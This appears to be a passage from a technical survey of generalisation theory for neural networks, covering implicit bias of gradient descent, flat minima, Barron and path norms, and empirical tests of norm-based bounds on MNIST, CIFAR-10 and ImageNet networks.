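In a very wide network, each neuron's weights may need to change only slightly to fit the data. The network is then almost a linear function of those changes, and gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest changes. It therefore minimises a different norm from the path norm.

Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, worked out this norm. For a single input variable, and after subtracting a suitable straight line from the labels, the trained network differs by order $1/\sqrt m$ from the exact fit $g$ that minimises

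$$\int\frac{\bigl(g''(x)-f_0''(x)\bigr)^2}{\zeta(x)}\,dx .$$

Here $f_0$ is the network before training, and $\zeta$ depends on the distribution of the initial weights and biases. For suitable uniform distributions $\zeta$ is constant, so if $f_0=0$ the result is a natural cubic spline. For standard Gaussian weights and biases, the penalty on curvature is proportional to $(1+x^2)^2$, so it is 25 times as large at $x=2$ as at the origin.

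Squaring $g''$ makes this norm large for functions with sharp bends. If the slope changes by 1 over an interval of width $h$, the integral of $|g''|$ is 1 for any $h$, but the integral of $(g'')^2$ is at least $1/h$, so it is at least 100 for $h=0.01$ and infinite for a sharp corner. A single ReLU neuron therefore has path norm 1 but infinite norm here.

With several input variables and a suitable initial distribution, the change from the initial function is a weighted sum of terms $\|x-x_j\|_2^3$ centred on the training inputs, plus a linear function. The coefficients depend linearly on the labels, so for $f_0=0$ this is a linear method, with the curse of dimensionality described earlier. Training a very wide network can therefore fit the data exactly without the minimum-norm guarantee. If the initial scale keeps the network in this regime, making it wider brings it closer to the kernel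 solution.

### Flat minima

The step size also influences which solutions gradient descent can reach. On the loss $\frac12h\theta^2$, which has curvature $h$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta h$, so the distance from the minimum grows if $h>2/\eta$. In a network, gradient descent can settle stably only at minima where the largest curvature of the loss is at most $2/\eta$, so larger steps require flatter minima.

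*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* connects flatness to a weighted path norm. Write each neuron as $a_k\,\mathrm{relu}(u_k\cdot x-t_k)$ with $\|u_k\|_2=1$. If the inputs lie in the unit ball, a stable solution with training loss $\hat R_n$ satisfies

$$\sum_k|a_k|\,g(u_k,t_k)\ \le\ \frac1\eta-\frac12+2\sqrt{2\hat R_n} .$$

The weight $g$ is small for neurons that are active on few training inputs, because they contribute little to the curvature of the average loss. For inputs spread uniformly over the ball, $g$ is of order $(1-|t|)^{d+2}$. In ten dimensions, a neuron active only on a cap of height 0.05 can have an output weight of about $4\times10^{15}$ and add only about 1 to the weighted sum, whereas it would add the full $4\times10^{15}$ to the ordinary path norm.

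This difference brings back the curse of dimensionality. For stable solutions with bounded outputs, the paper proves that the gap between population and empirical risk is at most of order $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$, up to logarithms. When the target has a bounded weighted norm and the labels are noisy, no method can guarantee a mean squared error that falls faster than

$$n^{-2/(d+1)}\qquad\text{for } d>1 .$$

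The proof packs exponentially many caps around the edge of the ball and places large neurons on them. In ten dimensions, halving this lower bound takes about 45 times as many examples, compared with 3.4 times at the minimax rate for the ordinary variation norm. The worst-case gap for stable solutions has a lower bound of the same order. Flatness therefore implies generalisation as $n$ grows, but not at the rates that hold for small path norms.

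These are worst-case results, and gradient descent might avoid the bad flat solutions. The same paper tested this with networks of 2,048 neurons, trained on 512 examples with ten inputs, a linear target and noise of variance 1. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each neuron ended up active on at most about 10 percent of the examples, and the mean squared error was about 1.1. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, all neurons remained active and the error was about 0.055. Because both step size and weight decay changed between runs, the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. The first run still shows that gradient descent can reach the kind of flat solution used in the lower bound, with large weights on rarely active neurons.

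## Whether targets and trained networks have small norms

The error bounds barely depend on the input dimension, $d$, as long as the target's norm stays the same. But for many targets the norm grows with $d$, and the number of examples the bounds require then grows at least as fast as the square of the norm.

### Targets with moderate norms

A single neuron with $\|b\|_1+|c|=1$ has Barron norm at most 1 in any dimension. If a network of ten such neurons with output weights of $\pm0.1$ generates the labels, the target's norm is also at most 1.

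Even a single neuron can have a large norm if it depends on many inputs. The ReLU of the average of $d$ inputs has norm 1, but if the inputs are independent random signs, the average typically has magnitude about $1/\sqrt d$. Rescaling the neuron so that its output is of order 1 raises the norm to about $\sqrt d$, which is 28 for an image with 784 pixels.

For smooth targets, Barron's Fourier criterion gives an upper bound. Suppose that $f(x)=\int F(\xi)\,e^{i\xi\cdot x}\,d\xi$. For inputs in the unit ball and Euclidean input weights, the version that E and Wojtowytsch (2020) quote in *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions* bounds the norm by

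$$4\int\bigl(1+\|\xi\|_2^2\bigr)\,|F(\xi)|\,d\xi .$$

The squared frequency appears because a wave of frequency $\xi$ has a second derivative of order $\|\xi\|_2^2$, and the neurons must produce these changes of slope. For the Gaussian bump $\exp(-\|x\|_2^2/(2s^2))$, $F$ is a Gaussian density with variance $1/s^2$ in each coordinate, so the bound is $4(1+d/s^2)$. With $s=1$ and $d=100$, the bound is 404. A norm that grows linearly with $d$ multiplies the required number of examples by $d^2$, which is large but not exponential in $d$.

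General smoothness is a much less useful guarantee. A function with more than $d/2+2$ square-integrable derivatives satisfies the criterion, but for 100 inputs that means more than 52 derivatives. The criterion also excludes every function with a corner, including some that small networks represent exactly. For example, the one-dimensional triangle $\max(1-|x|,0)$ needs only three neurons and has a total slope change of 4, but its Fourier integral is infinite.

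### Corners on curved surfaces

In two or more dimensions, the cone $\max(1-\|x\|_2,0)$ has infinite Barron norm, although its slope never exceeds 1. This is because its corner runs along the unit sphere, which is curved, while a ReLU neuron bends along a flat hyperplane. A continuous spread of neurons smooths out these bends, so a corner can remain only where neurons that bend along the same hyperplane carry a positive share of the total weight. There can be only countably many such hyperplanes. E and Wojtowytsch proved that the points where a function in Barron space is not differentiable lie in a countable collection of flat subspaces. Barron space therefore excludes the cone and the distance to any curved surface.

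A function with finite norm can have a corner at a single point. For example, $\|x\|_2$ is proportional to the average of $|\nu\cdot x|$ over all unit vectors $\nu$, and its norm without biases is about $2.5\sqrt d$.

Networks may still be able to approximate the function even if its norm is infinite. Rounding the cone's edge slightly can make the norm finite, but the guarantee then has to account for both the approximation error and the rounded function's norm.

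### A norm that grows exponentially with the dimension

In *Optimal bump functions for shallow ReLU networks*, Wojtowytsch (2022) studied a target for which the growth of the norm cancels the advantage over kernel methods. Suppose half the inputs lie within ½ of the origin and have label 1, while the other half lie at distances between 1 and 2 and have label 0. The target may take any values in the gap between them. Let $d$ be odd and at least 3, and let the norm exclude biases.

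Averaging a function over all rotations cannot raise its norm, so it is enough to consider functions of the form

$$f(x)=\text{average of } g(\nu\cdot x)\text{ over all unit vectors }\nu,$$

where $g$ is a symmetric function of one variable. For $f$ to be 1 on the inner ball and 0 on the outer shell, all bends of $g$ on the positive side must lie between ½ and 1. If $g$ changes slope by $\mu_i$ at position $s_i$, these changes must also satisfy

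$$\sum_i\mu_is_i=1,\qquad \sum_i\mu_is_i^{2k}=0\quad\text{for } k=0,1,\dots,\tfrac{d-1}{2}.$$

Now take any polynomial $P$ that contains only even powers up to $d-1$. The conditions imply that $\sum_i\mu_iP(s_i)=0$, and therefore

$$1=\sum_i\mu_i\bigl(s_i-P(s_i)\bigr)\le\Bigl(\sum_i|\mu_i|\Bigr)\max_{1/2\le s\le1}|s-P(s)| .$$

The norm is $2\sum_i|\mu_i|$, because $g$ has the same bends on the negative side. It is therefore at least 2 divided by the error with which even polynomials can approximate $s$ between ½ and 1. That error shrinks exponentially with the degree, so the norm grows exponentially with $d$. For an inner ball of radius $\varepsilon$, Wojtowytsch's lower bound on the norm is

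$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{(1-\varepsilon^2)^{(d+1)/2}} .$$

If the label 1 is required only at the origin, the bends can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The polynomial must approximate $|s|$ near its corner at zero, and the error shrinks only like $1/d$. The norm of this peak grows linearly, at about $7.1d$. Wojtowytsch states a limit of about $3.6d$, but the exact solution for $d=3$ has norm 16. The limit depends on Bernstein's constant, and the standard value of that constant also implies about $7.1d$.

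A second hidden layer avoids the exponential growth. The first layer computes the distance $r=\|x\|_2$, and the second applies the ramp $[\mathrm{relu}(1-r)-\mathrm{relu}(\varepsilon-r)]/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 1 for $r\le\varepsilon$ and 0 for $r\ge 1$. Multiplying the two layers' norms gives a path norm of about $2\sqrt{2\pi d}/(1-\varepsilon)$. The table uses $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$.

| Inputs $d$ | Peak at the origin, one hidden layer | Inner ball, one hidden layer (at least) | Inner ball, two hidden layers (at most) |
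|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 360 | 3,200 | 71 |
| 101 | 710 | 5.9 million | 100 |
| 201 | 1,400 | $1.5\times10^{13}$ | 142 |

With clipped outputs, the error bound for two-layer networks is of order $C/\sqrt n$ for a target of norm $C$. For the inner ball with 101 input variables, ignoring constants, the bound falls below 1 only when $n$ exceeds about $3.5\times10^{13}$. Each additional input variable multiplies this threshold by at least 4/3. The bound still shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but the number of examples required for a useful guarantee grows exponentially with the number of input variables, as it does in kernel guarantees for a single neuron. A large bound does not prove that the minimum-norm fit predicts badly. The same task would be easy for any method that receives $\|x\|_2$ as an input.

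### Estimating the target's norm from data

For real data nobody knows the target function, and a finite sample cannot give an upper bound on its norm, because the target could have spikes of any height between the training inputs. For example, $\sin(20\pi x)$ is zero at the eleven points $0,0.1,\dots,1$. If these are the training inputs, the minimum-norm fit is the zero function, with norm 0, while the target's total slope change between 0 and 1 is about 2,500.

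With clean labels, the norm $Q_n$ of the minimum-norm fit to $n$ examples is a lower bound on the target's norm. Adding examples adds constraints, so $Q_n$ cannot fall as the sample grows. It is encouraging if $Q_n$ levels off, but a later example could still raise it. If it keeps growing, the target may have a very large or infinite norm, or the labels may be noisy.

The norm of a trained network is not a substitute for $Q_n$. The target and any network that fits the data exactly both have norms of at least $Q_n$, so either norm can be larger than the other. A large measured norm may only mean that training stopped at a norm far above the minimum, or that the network contains neurons that cancel each other.

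### Norms that grew with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how the norms of trained networks change with the sample size. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, using stochastic gradient descent with one example per step. Training stopped when the score of the correct digit exceeded every other score by at least 10 on 99 percent of the training images.

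The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$. But the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$. The generalisation bounds based on these quantities grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Quadrupling the training set therefore cut the test error by a factor of about 1.8 but raised the bounds by a factor of at least 2.6.

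Such growth is compatible with the theorems for clean labels, because those theorems limit only the norm of the minimum-norm fit, and Nagarajan and Kolter trained without an explicit penalty. They also measured norms other than the path norm, and the bounds improved with larger batches. Still, their result shows that ordinary training can produce norms that grow with $n$, even on a data set with few labelling errors.

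They also constructed examples in which gradient descent reaches a very small test error, yet every two-sided uniform convergence bound is nearly useless. This holds even if the bound covers only the low-error predictors that gradient descent finds. They note that the argument leaves open whether uniform convergence can work for training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

### Path norms of ImageNet networks

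Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, extended path-norm bounds to networks with pooling and skip connections, so that the bounds could be evaluated on standard image classifiers. They applied the bound to ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, trained on about 1.27 million ImageNet images. For the cross-entropy loss, the bound on the expected gap between test and training loss is about 0.12 times the path norm. The bound is informative only if the path norm is at most about 10.

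The measured path norm was $1.3\times10^{30}$. For deeper residual networks, the value was too large for the 32-bit number format they used.

A sum over paths can become this large because a network has so many paths. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) puts the number in a ResNet18 at about $10^{53}$. Squaring the contributions before adding them, then taking the square root of the total, gives only 250 for the same network, but Gonon and colleagues had no generalisation bound based on that quantity. The ordinary path norm also reflects the worst case, in which every path is active at once and no positive contribution cancels a negative one. At a max-pooling neuron that selects the largest of nine values, only one ninth of the paths are active, but the norm counts all of them.

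Gonon and colleagues reduced the path norm to about $10^{17}$ through 19 rounds of removing the smallest weights and retraining the rest. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned networks were more accurate on test images than the original, so good predictions do not require a path norm of $10^{30}$. However, $10^{17}$ is still too large for the bound to be informative. None of these networks was trained to have a small path norm, and whether such training could combine high accuracy with an informative bound remained open.

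A norm could still help to compare networks when the bound is far too large. Gonon and colleagues cite two large empirical comparisons of generalisation measures from 2020, one by Jiang and colleagues and the other by Dziugaite and colleagues. In these comparisons, the path norm tended to increase with the gap between test and training error, whereas products of layer norms tended to decrease. However, the path norm's correlation with the gap was unreliable when the networks differed in depth.

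### Low-rank networks

More recent bounds use other properties of trained weights, such as low rank. Ledent and colleagues tested their rank-based bounds on MNIST with networks of width 300 to 700. To encourage low rank, they used weight decay and placed four linear layers before each of the three nonlinear hidden layers. As the width increased, accuracy stayed about the same and their bounds grew more slowly than the alternatives.

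They trained networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, and limited every layer's spectral norm to 1. The rank-based bounds stayed roughly constant between widths of 300 and 700 for moderate values of the exponent $p$ in their rank measure, and so did the test error. A parameter-counting bound grew in proportion to the width. The rank-based bounds began to grow again at widths of 800 to 1,000.

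These comparisons omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they show only how the bounds change with width. For 60,000 examples and a loss of at most 1, the full theorem for fully connected networks multiplies its capacity term by more than 40. The experiments support low rank as an explanation for why extra width does little harm, but they give no useful numerical guarantee.

### Shallow networks with bounds below 1

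Lei and Xie obtained much smaller values for two-layer ReLU networks by measuring the path norm from the initial weights. One task was to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST, with 13,007 training images and widths from 64 to 262,144 neurons. The other was to distinguish aeroplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images and widths up to 131,072 neurons. They scaled every image to length one and repeated each experiment five times.

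Their bound on the gap between population and empirical risk, with all constants included, stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks, for a loss between 0 and 1. None of the other bounds they computed did. The widest network had about 270 million parameters, more than 20,000 for each training image.

Much of the improvement comes from measuring the path norm from the initial weights instead of from zero. With the standard random initial weights they used, the ordinary path norm is about $1.6\sqrt m$ before training starts. For the MNIST task, this makes the ordinary path-norm bound exceed 1 at a few hundred neurons and reach about 29 at the largest width. The path norm measured from the initial weights stayed small after training and was nearly the same at every width. The bound based on it also has a term for the initial hidden weights, which grows like $\sqrt m$. That term is about 0.4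 at 262,144 neurons and would exceed 1 on its own at roughly two million.

A value below 1 is also modest for two classes, because random guessing is wrong only half the time and the training loss must still be added to the gap. Both tasks are easy, and training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1 or after a fixed number of passes through the data, so the networks may not fit the data exactly. A small distance from the initial weights also does not imply a small Barron norm. The experiments show that a norm can give a non-trivial bound for a very wide trained network, but they do not test the guarantee for minimum-norm fits.

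### Assumptions about inputs and sampling

The bounds also require inputs of limited size. Pixel values satisfy this automatically, but rescaling them changes the constants. After the usual normalisation, the largest ImageNet input value is about 2.6 instead of 1, and Gonon and colleagues multiply their bound by this factor. Gaussian inputs have no upper limit. Among 50,000 examples with 3,072 Gaussian coordinates each, the largest coordinate is typically about 6, so a bound based on the largest observed value would grow by a similar factor.

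The training examples must also be independent. If a data set contains ten copies of every image, the sample size in the bound is the number of different images. Neighbouring frames of a video cause a similar problem, because each adds much less information than an independent example.

Finally, the population risk is the expected loss on fresh examples from the training distribution. If the labelling rule stays the same and no region of input space is more than $k$ times as likely under the test distribution as under the training distribution, then the test risk is at most $k$ times the population risk. No such bound holds for inputs that the training distribution never produces. In the earlier example with inputs 0 and 1 and labels 1 and 0, the minimum-norm interpolants $\mathrm{relu}(1-x)$ and $1-\mathrm{relu}(x)$ predict 2 and 1 respectively at $x=-1$.

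A small norm limits the error near the training inputs, whatever the test distribution. If no input coordinate changes by more than $h$, a network with path norm $C$ changes its prediction by at most $Ch$. If the labels are clean and the target also has norm at most $C$, such a network that fits the training data exactly therefore has an error of at most $2Ch$ at any input within $h$ of a training input in every coordinate. For $C=1$ and $h=0.1$ this limit is 0.2, but covering the cube of possible inputs this closely takes $10^d$ training examples.
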